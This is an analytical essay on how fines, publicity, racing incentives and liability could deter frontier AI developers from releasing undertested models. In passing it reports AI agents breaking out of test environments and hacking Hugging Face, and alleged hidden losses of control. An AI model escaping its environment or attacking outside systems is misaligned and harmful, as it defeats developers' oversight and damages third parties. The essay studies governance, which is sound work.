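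The usual explanation is that customers and investors can change how they deal with a company, while its other victims do no business with it that they could withdraw. Someone who learns that a bank sold unsuitable mortgages has reason to expect bad treatment there. But a paper mill's customers can still expect good paper after it pollutes a river, perhaps at a lower price because the mill saved money on filters. The people downstream may be furious, but they usually aren't the mill's customers.

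In the formula for the expected penalty, $p(F + L)$, the reputational loss $L$ is close to zero when a company harms outsiders, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from the fine. Armour and his co-authors therefore argued in VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties for such harm. The British fines they studied were only slightly larger in those cases, so the total penalty was much smaller where the victims had the least power to protect themselves.

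Even a large reputational loss depends on someone discovering the violation. Karpoff and colleagues could study only companies that the authorities caught, so they didn't know how many others had falsified their accounts.

### Publicity as a penalty

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about employers with serious safety violations. It generally issued one when the penalty reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Where the cutoff was $40,000, employers with penalties of $39,000 and $41,000 had probably behaved about equally badly, but the second was much more likely to be named in the paper.

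Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine. After a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within five kilometers had 73 percent fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The effect weakened with distance but was still visible 50 kilometers away. Other research had found that inspecting a workplace directly cut its later violations by 48 percent.

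Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. That number adds up estimated effects over many workplaces, so it is less certain than the finding that a press release achieves more than an inspection. A 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gave the number as "at least 40", and even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

The releases improved compliance only where labor unions were strong. This suggests that nearby employers were worried about their own workers, and had not simply learned that OSHA was handing out large fines, as the paper mills learned from each other's. A union could use a story about a dangerous factory nearby to demand changes in its own. Customers sometimes reacted too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavoring supplier a week after OSHA publicized the supplier's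 violations. A former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

Publicity can therefore be a powerful sanction even when the fine is small, provided it reaches people who didn't already know about the violation and can act on it. A press release would add much less to what people know about a frontier AI developer than about a small factory, because reporters follow frontier developers constantly. An agency can also stop publicizing violations as easily as it can start. OSHA ended its publicity policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

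### Who could punish a frontier developer?

Research on other industries suggests that the market would punish an AI developer much more for harming its customers than for harming other people. An undertested AI agent might delete a customer's files or leak its trade secrets. It might also help a criminal attack a hospital that has no contract with the developer.

The difference could decide whether a company waits. The earlier estimate valued a three-month lead for Anthropic at $425 million and assumed a 0.2 probability of sanction. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026. If it were found to have harmed customers and lost the British average of 2.31 percent of its value, the loss would be about $22 billion. The expected loss would then be about $4.5 billion, over ten times the gain from the lead. That percentage is probably too high for Anthropic, because the British companies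 were worth about £24 billion on average and the larger ones lost proportionately less. But even without a fine, a reputational loss of 0.22 percent would make waiting worthwhile.

If the harm fell on outsiders and the market ignored it, Anthropic would be back to comparing its gain with the fine.

#### Customers and governments

Anthropic has reason to worry about losing its customers' trust. When it prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to list its main business risks in a filing with US regulators. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that a few customers and distributors, including SpaceX and Microsoft, account for a large portion of Anthropic's revenue. The company also courts businesses by stressing safety. If a large customer lost faith in those promises and left, it could hurt Anthropic more than losing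 a thousand individual subscribers.

In the clearest case of a customer leaving an AI company in 2026, the customer objected to the company's restrictions, not to a lack of caution. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company wouldn't permit every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in the filing that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that other customers may delay or forgo purchases.

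In this case, a customer punished a developer for restricting its product. Concern for its reputation pushes a company toward whatever its customers want, which may be more caution or less.

The dispute doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It might have risen further without the dispute, but any damage was small compared with the growth in demand.

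Business customers complained most visibly about the price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz blamed Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth on disappointing models, problems over data retention and a strong rival model from OpenAI, all of which affect what the customer gets.

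#### Staff, insurers and investors

Employees may be the most important exception to the rule that trading partners ignore harm to outsiders. Many AI researchers chose their employer partly for its stance on safety, and they are hard to replace. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*). The researcher had joined that year because of the company's reputation for safety, according to the newsletter The State of AI. One resignation won't delay a model, but losing a whole research team might. Johnson's results for unions suggest that publicity works best when employees have this kind of bargaining power.

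Insurers could also penalize a bad safety record by raising premiums or refusing cover. Their influence is weakest for the worst accidents. Anthropic warns in its filing that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic one.

Anthropic's IPO filing gives investors 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length is weak evidence of what managers fear, because companies list every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits. The State of AI makes the better point that warnings about dangerous AI used to help Anthropic stand out from its rivals, whereas in a prospectus the company is legally liable for what it says.

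Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus. The law is meant to protect people who buy the shares, so the filing covers risks to the public mainly where they could hurt the business.

A company can lose business for harming people who aren't its customers if its trading partners fear the association. SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok, warned its investors that "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" could bring reputational damage and a backlash from users or advertisers, according to Gizmodo. The people in such images may not be customers, but advertisers don't want their brands next to the images.

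Nobody can yet measure these losses for the leading AI companies the way economists have for banks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's have traded only since 19 November. Google and Meta have long price histories, but the effect of a small loss of trust in their models would be hard to separate from everything else that moves their share prices.

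### Why bad publicity may cost an AI company little

A customer who distrusts one frontier developer has few others to choose from. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described OpenAI and SpaceX as trailing Anthropic in the race, and Google as investing heavily to catch up. Anthropic and Meta had escapes of their own, so a customer who left OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack couldn't be confident of finding a safer supplier.

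Bad news about one company may also hurt the others. Anthropic's filing says that a serious incident involving any frontier model could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault. Shared damage weakens deterrence because the company that takes the risk bears only part of the loss. If an accident cost four equally sized developers $5 billion each, the industry would lose $20 billion, but the careless developer would weigh only its own $5 billion against its gain from releasing early. It also wouldn't fall behind the other three, since they would lose the same amount.

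Evidence that a model is dangerous can even attract customers. A report that a model broke out of its test environment and hacked a well-defended company will worry some customers, because it suggests that the developer has poor control over the model. But it also suggests that the model is extremely good at hacking, which appeals to customers who want to find the weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Mowshowitz's account of the third quarter fits this possibility, since Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the same three months that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That comparison proves little, because OpenAI also released a better model and might have done better still without the incident.

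These arguments are strongest for harm to outsiders, which was never likely to lose a company much business, and weaker for harm to customers. A business whose confidential files leak has a reason to switch even to a slightly worse model, and Axios wrote that Anthropic's lead over its rivals could be fleeting. If the leading models become more alike, customers will find it easier to switch, and a reputation for carelessness will drive more of them away.

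### What a legal finding adds to the headlines

A regulator's announcement moves the share price only if investors learn something new from it. Armour and colleagues dropped cases that had already leaked, so the British study measures what happens when investors learn of the misconduct and the penalty together. It can't show how much a finding adds to earlier press coverage. By the time a court rules on the Hugging Face attack, everyone with an interest in OpenAI will have known about the attack for years.

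A ruling would have more effect if it revealed facts that the company had kept private. California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its losses of control from the public. Unlike journalists, a court can force a company to hand over its internal messages, and those messages could change how customers see the company.

A finding of deception is probably the most damaging kind, because it gives customers reason to doubt the company's promises to them, even when the harm fell on others. A bank that uses OpenAI's models might not care that the company ran a risky test on someone else's systems. But it would care if a judge found that OpenAI had lied about its safeguards, because the bank relies on similar promises about its own data. A judgment based on evidence is harder to dismiss than press coverage of an accusation and a denial, and competitors can quote it in their sales pitches.

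Legal action can also drive away a company's customers even when it reveals nothing about the company's conduct. After the US government put an export control on Anthropic's new models in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum warned that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries, Fortune reported. Fear that another order might cut them off could be enough to make them switch, even if they didn't believe Anthropic had done anything wrong. Linthicum thought OpenAI might hesitate before its next release because of the prospect of losing billions in revenue this way.

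In the British cases, the size of the penalty didn't predict the size of the reputational loss. An AI regulator that can impose only small fines could still do a company serious damage by publishing exactly what the company did to its customers. It should be reluctant to withhold those details in exchange for a larger settlement. British regulators published a summary of the facts even when a company settled, which is one reason investors could react to the misconduct as well as the fine.

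If California published every incident, companies would report fewer of them. SB 53 avoids this by keeping reports confidential, but the state then gives up the pressure that publicity creates. It could keep confidentiality for companies that report promptly and name those it catches hiding an incident. A company that hid an incident would then risk a $1 million fine and the loss of its customers' trust.

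## Do penalties still work when a rival gains by releasing first?

So far we have treated a company's gain from breaking a rule as fixed. In a race, that gain depends on what rivals do. A company can take a rival's customers by releasing first, or lose its own by waiting while the rival releases.

### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B finish similar models on the same day. Each can release immediately, in breach of a testing rule, or comply and wait three months. The table shows what they earn, in millions of dollars, before any penalty.

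| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 100 each | A 20, B 150 |
| A releases | A 150, B 20 | 80 each |

If B waits, A earns 150 by releasing and 100 by waiting, so breaking the rule gains it 50. If B releases, A earns 80 by releasing too and 20 by waiting, so breaking the rule gains it 60. Without a penalty, A does better to release whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and earn 80 each, although they would have earned 100 each if both had waited.

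A company complies when the expected penalty exceeds its gain from breaking the rule, which here is either $50 million or $60 million. Both companies release if the expected penalty is below $50 million, and both wait if it is above $60 million. At a 0.2 probability of sanction, those limits correspond to fines of $250 million and $300 million.

Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. With an expected penalty of $55 million, A loses 5 by releasing if B waits but gains 5 by releasing if B releases. Both waiting is therefore stable, because neither company can do better by changing course alone, and both releasing is stable for the same reason. If A thinks B will wait with probability $q$, its average gain from releasing is

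$$50q + 60(1-q) = 60 - 10q$$

At a penalty of $55 million, A waits only if it thinks B is more likely than not to wait. At $51 million, A has to be more than 90 percent sure that B will wait before it waits too.

A company in this range has to judge how strict the regulator will be with its rival as well as with itself. If A expects the regulator to go easy on B, it expects B to release, so A releases too, even if A is certain that its own expected penalty is $55 million. The regulator could change A's decision without raising any fine by showing that it treats every company alike. The EU AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies at once, which may have helped show this.

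A penalty that is too low leaves the companies worse off without delaying release. If the expected penalty is $40 million, both still release, and each keeps an average of $40 million instead of $80 million.

These results depend on the payoffs. Suppose a company that waited while its rival released earned $40 million instead of $20 million, perhaps because some customers prefer a tested product. It would then gain only $40 million by releasing too, and an expected penalty of $45 million would lead one company to release and the other to wait. The game also assumes that the companies are equally strong and choose only once.

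### Why companies may want a rule that binds them all

If the expected penalty is above $60 million for both companies, both benefit from the law, because each earns $100 million instead of $80 million and never pays a fine. A promise to each other would not achieve this, because either company could earn $150 million by breaking it.

If the law covers only A, then A waits and earns 20 while B earns 150. A therefore has good reason to support a law that covers both companies and to oppose one that covers only itself. A would benefit most from a law that covers only B, which is a reason to be suspicious when a company asks for regulation.

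Employees of the leading AI companies described a similar predicament in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that work, but the letter did not commit any company to slowing down.

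John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In the two-company game, this common knowledge would raise $q$, each company's confidence that the other will wait. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay or its general direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Hassabis added that "the details need working through". Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

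Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators access. A company gives up much less by granting this access alone than by delaying a model alone. Amodei looked to coordination among democratic countries for common safety standards, and he proposed legislation in November.

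David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company would refuse to slow down alone whether or not it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, so refusal reveals little about its motives. Support for a law that could seriously hurt the company is better evidence. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models, which could cost Anthropic far more than a fine. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya objected that the plan from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would also stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A law can put Anthropic at risk of large losses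 and still concentrate power in it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have held back work on a model without waiting for a rival to do the same. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz reported, and in November Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks. A company that delays alone evidently doesn't always lose as much as it does in the game, at least when the delay lasts only a few weeks.

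### Safety frameworks that make an exception for rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said in their safety frameworks that their precautions may depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

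Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed in a similar direction. Version 3, published in February 2026, separated what the company would do by itself from what it recommended for the industry. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. Berkowitz noted in September that the company had gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone.

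There is a reasonable case for such exceptions. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, one company's refusal to sell a similar model protects few people. The case is weaker when the danger is losing control of a model, because each new model adds its own risk.

The exceptions have legal consequences because California, New York and Illinois punish large developers for breaking their own frameworks. If a framework allows weaker safeguards once a rival has dropped its own, a company that uses the exception may not be breaking the law. In the two-company game, only the first company to release would then face a penalty. The second still gains 60 by following, so the outcome where both release remains stable however large the fine is. A legislature could prevent this by setting minimum safeguards that apply whatever rivals do.

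### Models of a longer race

Companies in a real race make many decisions before anyone wins. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which each company is either careful or careless, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Careful companies pay for safety in every round. Careless companies avoid that expense and work faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned, and they lose a round's earnings if they are caught in that round.

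In one of the main examples, careless companies work 1.5 times as fast, the race takes a careful company 100 rounds, and the prize is 10,000. Each round also brings in 4 to share and costs a careful company 1, but these sums are so small beside the prize that we can ignore them. Two careful companies share the prize and earn 50 each per round. A careless company facing a careful one takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round. Two careless companies earn 75 each. The careless figures then have to be multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster:

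| Disaster risk if careless | Both careful | Careless against careful | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |

At a 20 percent risk, companies are careless and earn more that way. At 90 percent, they are careful. The dilemma arises at 60 percent, where both would earn more by being careful but each can do better by being careless. For a speed $s$ and disaster risk $p_r$, it occurs when

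$$1 - \frac{1}{s} < p_r < 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

At a speed of 1.5, that means a risk between 33 and 78 percent. The lower limit is the risk at which two careful companies start to earn more than two careless ones. The upper limit is the risk at which being careful becomes the better choice against a rival equally likely to be careful or careless. Han and colleagues use that test because they assume companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In the two-company game, the same test gives a required expected penalty of $55 million.

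Neither limit depends on the chance of getting caught. At a disaster risk of 60 percent, careless companies took over even when they had a 50 percent chance of detection in every round. Losing one round's earnings hardly matters to a company that can still win the prize. Detection did discourage carelessness in a race of a million rounds, where the prize is small compared with the earnings along the way. These results suggest that a court may achieve little by taking the profits from an early AI release if the company keeps the market position it gained.

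#### When sanctions help and when they go too far

In a later version of the model, careful companies can slow a careless rival down by giving up some of their own speed. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives examples such as reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. If the sanction stops the careless company completely, it can no longer beat a careful one to the prize. At a 60 percent risk, the payoff is then 50 for two careful companies and 30 for two careless ones, so being careful is the better choice. A sanction this strong, which is more like a stop order than a fine, removes the whole dilemma even if it also stops the company that imposes it.

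The same sanction can do damage when the risk of disaster is low. If it harms the punisher little and the target a lot, it also discourages fast development in races where both companies would earn more by being careless. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know the risk in advance, which is rarely possible with a new technology. In several scenarios, helping careful companies move faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge with them, made development safer without this drawback.

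These models probably overstate the danger of suppressing innovation. They include only the developers' gains and losses, so a 20 percent chance of disaster is acceptable in them whenever the extra speed is worth more to the companies. At that risk, the two careless companies together earn 20 more per round than two careful ones would. If the average harm to everyone else were above 20 per round, carelessness would be worse overall. The models also assume that winning 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much per round, which favors speed.

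#### Commitments backed by punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a third version, in which two companies can agree to be careful before the race begins. If a company breaks this agreement, its rival or an outside institution slows it down, but a company that refuses to commit goes unpunished.

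But companies that are willing to commit are careful only if their rival commits too. A company that refuses therefore races against another careless company and earns 30 per round, instead of the 60 it would earn by openly racing against a careful one. If it pretends to commit, it faces punishment. At a 60 percent risk, it does best to commit and keep its word. At 20 percent, both companies can decline to commit and race, so the arrangement doesn't slow them down when speed is useful, and no regulator has to estimate the risk.

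In these simulations, commitments produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone. But two companies can also both refuse to commit when the danger falls mainly on the public. With more than two companies, a single refusal might lead the others to abandon their promises.

The American state laws resemble this arrangement because they punish a company for breaking a framework it wrote itself. But a company can't opt out of them, and its promise doesn't depend on a rival's unless its framework includes that condition. A company can also keep its promises vague, whereas in the model everyone can tell whether a competitor was careful.

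### People and language models in the same race

Experiments can test whether people behave as such models predict. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models playing a short version of the race with about 340 people who had played it in an earlier study by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. A player who was careless in a round advanced 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The leader won a prize of 100 but could then lose everything. The chance of that loss rose with the leader's share of careless rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

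Over the first five rounds, people were careless 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People also varied much more among themselves. The human group included all eleven common patterns of play, whereas 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly careful ones.

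The human results are more useful for thinking about companies, and they don't support the sharp thresholds of the race models. The theory predicted careless play 98 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 2 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 90 percent, but the original study found no clear difference between the two conditions. The opponent's choice in the previous round was the best predictor of a person's choice. This agrees with the two-company game, where expectations about the rival can decide the outcome, although the finding comes from an exploratory analysis of people playing for a small experimental prize.

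It is unclear how well the language models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. The experiment shows how people and models behave in a race, but it can't show whether a penalty would have slowed them, because no player faced one.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

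Frontier developers also depend on companies that aren't their rivals. A hospital software firm may adapt a developer's model for its own customers, and the developer and the firm can each leave the safety work to the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showed that a weak rule aimed only at the firm adapting the model can then reduce safety. The rule is weak because it requires little. Everyone obeys it in the paper's model, so a larger penalty would not change the result.

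In their simplest example, the product's revenue equals its safety level, because customers pay more for a safer product. The developer first raises safety from zero, and the adapter then raises it further. Each pays a cost equal to the square of its own increase. The two have agreed beforehand to split the revenue equally.

Without a rule, each company adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer and the adapter each add 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety, and keeps 0.1875.

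Now the government requires the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the product's current level of 0.5. The developer can now spend nothing and rely on the adapter to meet the requirement. The adapter's costs rise to 0.2401, just under its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it stays in business. The developer also receives 0.245, at no cost, which is more than it earned before. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

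A lower minimum can reduce safety even more. At 0.38, the developer still earns slightly more by spending nothing (0.19), and safety falls by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as it did before, so the rule has no effect. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't backfire, because it requires at least as much safety as the market would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some minimum will backfire.

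The better solution is to regulate both companies. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles and each company keeps 0.25 instead of 0.1875. A private promise wouldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had invested, the adapter would have earned more by adding less than it promised. As in the two-company game, a binding rule lets each company trust the other to do its part.

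The EU's AI Act and the American frontier laws put duties on developers, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires in this model. A government runs a greater risk if it regulates only the uses of AI, such as medical advice or lending, and sets the standard below what good products already achieve.

#### When competition makes companies more careful

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about competition. It models one developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. Accidents cost these businesses money, so one that invests in safety has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. As a result, the businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit.

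A minimum standard never reduces safety in this model. This may be partly because the developer invests before negotiating its fees, so its customers pay less if it neglects safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to divide the revenue before the developer invests, which makes neglect more profitable for the developer.

Even with competition, the developer may invest too little in safety because its fees capture only part of what that work is worth to customers. Stronger competition among the agencies can also reduce total spending on safety by cutting the profits that fund it. The model assumes perfect enforcement and similar agencies, and it leaves out catastrophic risks.

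In Han and colleagues' race model, safety slows a company down, and the first to finish takes the prize. When companies compete for customers, safety can help them instead. For example, a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice harms its own customers and loses money. Competition for customers may therefore make frontier developers more careful about harming them, but like concern for reputation, it may do little to prevent harm to anyone else.

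### Rivals beyond the law's reach

A law that covers A can delay A's model even if B is abroad and free to release its own. But A then earns 20 instead of 80, and some of its customers may move to B's less tested product. Amodei accepted this limit on his own proposal, writing that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

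How long a leader can delay without losing its lead depends partly on how the follower makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it came closer. A single three-month delay would therefore leave the leader in front. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months.

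Delaying a release also shrinks a company's lead less than delaying the research behind it. The company can keep working on its next model while the current one is in testing. It loses more of its lead if it also has to stop using the new model internally, because it may be using that model to build the next one.

Gan found that domestic rules can make the world less safe when a foreign rival keeps racing. Two of the rules tested, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before new models could help with research, lowered the chance that the leading country would cause a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one. Both rules slowed the leader mostly at the end, when models were most powerful and the follower could catch up.

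Both countries could instead agree to slow down and monitor each other. In Gan's model, such an agreement works as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a cheater could catch up faster each month. In the main example, the agreement can be sustained for only about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures are a poor guide to actual dates because they depend on assumptions about the size of the lead and the danger of AI, many of them taken from a forecasting group's scenario. The general point that an agreement to pause may need stronger monitoring the longer it lasts seems more dependable.

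Chinese developers also face rules at home. Since 2023, China has required providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch. These rules have focused heavily on political content, so they may do little to delay a model that is good at hacking. But because of them, a Chinese company can't always release a model as soon as it is ready.

#### Access to a large market

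Governments can regulate some foreign companies by setting conditions for doing business in their markets. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls Europe's version of this the Brussels effect. Under the AI Act, for example, an American and a Chinese developer competing for European customers face the same maximum fine as a share of their revenue. If each expects the European Commission to enforce the law against the other, neither has to fear losing those customers by delaying its release.

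This works only if the foreign company wants to stay. A company that earns less than 3 percent of its revenue in Europe would lose less in a year by leaving than by paying the maximum fine. A foreign company can also launch at home and hold the model back only in Europe. European customers then could not buy the untested model directly, but the company would still gain its lead everywhere else, and its rivals would feel the same pressure to hurry.

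Collecting a penalty is harder when the company has no staff or property in the market. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, which shows that a government can sometimes act through local businesses when it can't reach the developer.

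Even that doesn't work well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer may earn nothing from European users, and an order to withdraw the model can't remove the copies they have already downloaded. A government could still forbid cloud companies and large businesses from using the model. That would preserve much of the market for developers that follow the rules, but it would do little to stop a criminal who already has a copy.

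## What can deter a harm that a company could never pay for?

A company is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for the full harm it might cause. Courts can't collect more than the company has, so damages beyond that amount don't affect the company's choices. Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. A $50 million precaution would remove the risk, so society should want the developer to take it. But the developer is worth only $2 billion, and the worst that can happen to it is bankruptcy. Its expected loss is therefore

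$$0.01 \times \$2\text{ billion} = \$20\text{ million}$$

The developer refuses the precaution and is $30 million better off on average. It would take the precaution only if the company were worth more than $5 billion.

The largest developers could lose far more than $10 billion, since investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June. But AI might also cause much larger harms. Economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping someone start a similar pandemic, the expected harm would be $16 billion in the United States alone. The expected loss to Anthropic's owners would be less than $1 billion, even if paying for the harm wiped out the company's entire value.

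A disaster that ended organized government would leave no court to collect a penalty, so the expected penalty for causing one is zero, whatever penalty the statute sets. Executives would still have a reason to be careful, because they would suffer too, but they might consider only the danger to themselves and people close to them. An executive who accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of death for the company's success would be accepting it for everyone else as well. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate.

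### Liability without proof of fault

A victim ordinarily has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a firm that blasts with dynamite and a neighbor who keeps a tiger. American law holds both strictly liable because such activities are uncommon and stay dangerous even when people take care. Weil thinks frontier AI belongs in the same category.

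Strict liability is most useful when outsiders don't know what a careful developer would have done. The victim doesn't have to identify the missing precaution, and identifying it may require knowledge that only the developer has. The developer also has a reason to invent better safeguards, because it pays even for accidents that no existing safeguard would have prevented.

But strict liability doesn't make a company any richer, and Shavell showed that negligence can work better when assets are limited. Suppose the $50 million precaution only cuts the risk of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. It still prevents $60 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. A developer worth $6 billion would have these incentives:

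| Rule | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $60 million | $24 million | $36 million |
| Negligence | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |

Under strict liability, the developer won't spend $50 million on precautions that would save it only $36 million. It will spend the money under a negligence rule, because taking reasonable care frees it from liability. Negligence loses this advantage when the court can't tell which precautions were reasonable, as is often the case with a new kind of model.

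Amodei wants to keep liability based on fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that AI companies should pay when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits. Amodei also argued that liability is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz agreed on both points.

Under either rule, the victim has to prove that the model caused the harm, and a developer can fight hard against such a claim. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. Causation could be even harder to prove after a biological attack if the attacker had used several models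 and a textbook. If victims had a 30 percent chance of proving their case, the $20 million expected loss in the first example would fall to $6 million.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove which company caused a harm. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't show whose pills their mothers had taken. That worked because the pills were interchangeable. AI models differ in their safeguards, so dividing damages by market share would make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones. A legislature could instead presume that a model contributed to a harm if its logs show it gave substantial help, and let the developer try to prove otherwise.

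### Insurance for the part a company can't pay

A government can also forbid a developer to operate without enough insurance to cover the harm it might do. The developer in the first example would have to buy $10 billion of cover. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $100 million without the precaution and nothing with it, so spending $50 million on the precaution would save the developer $100 million in premiums.

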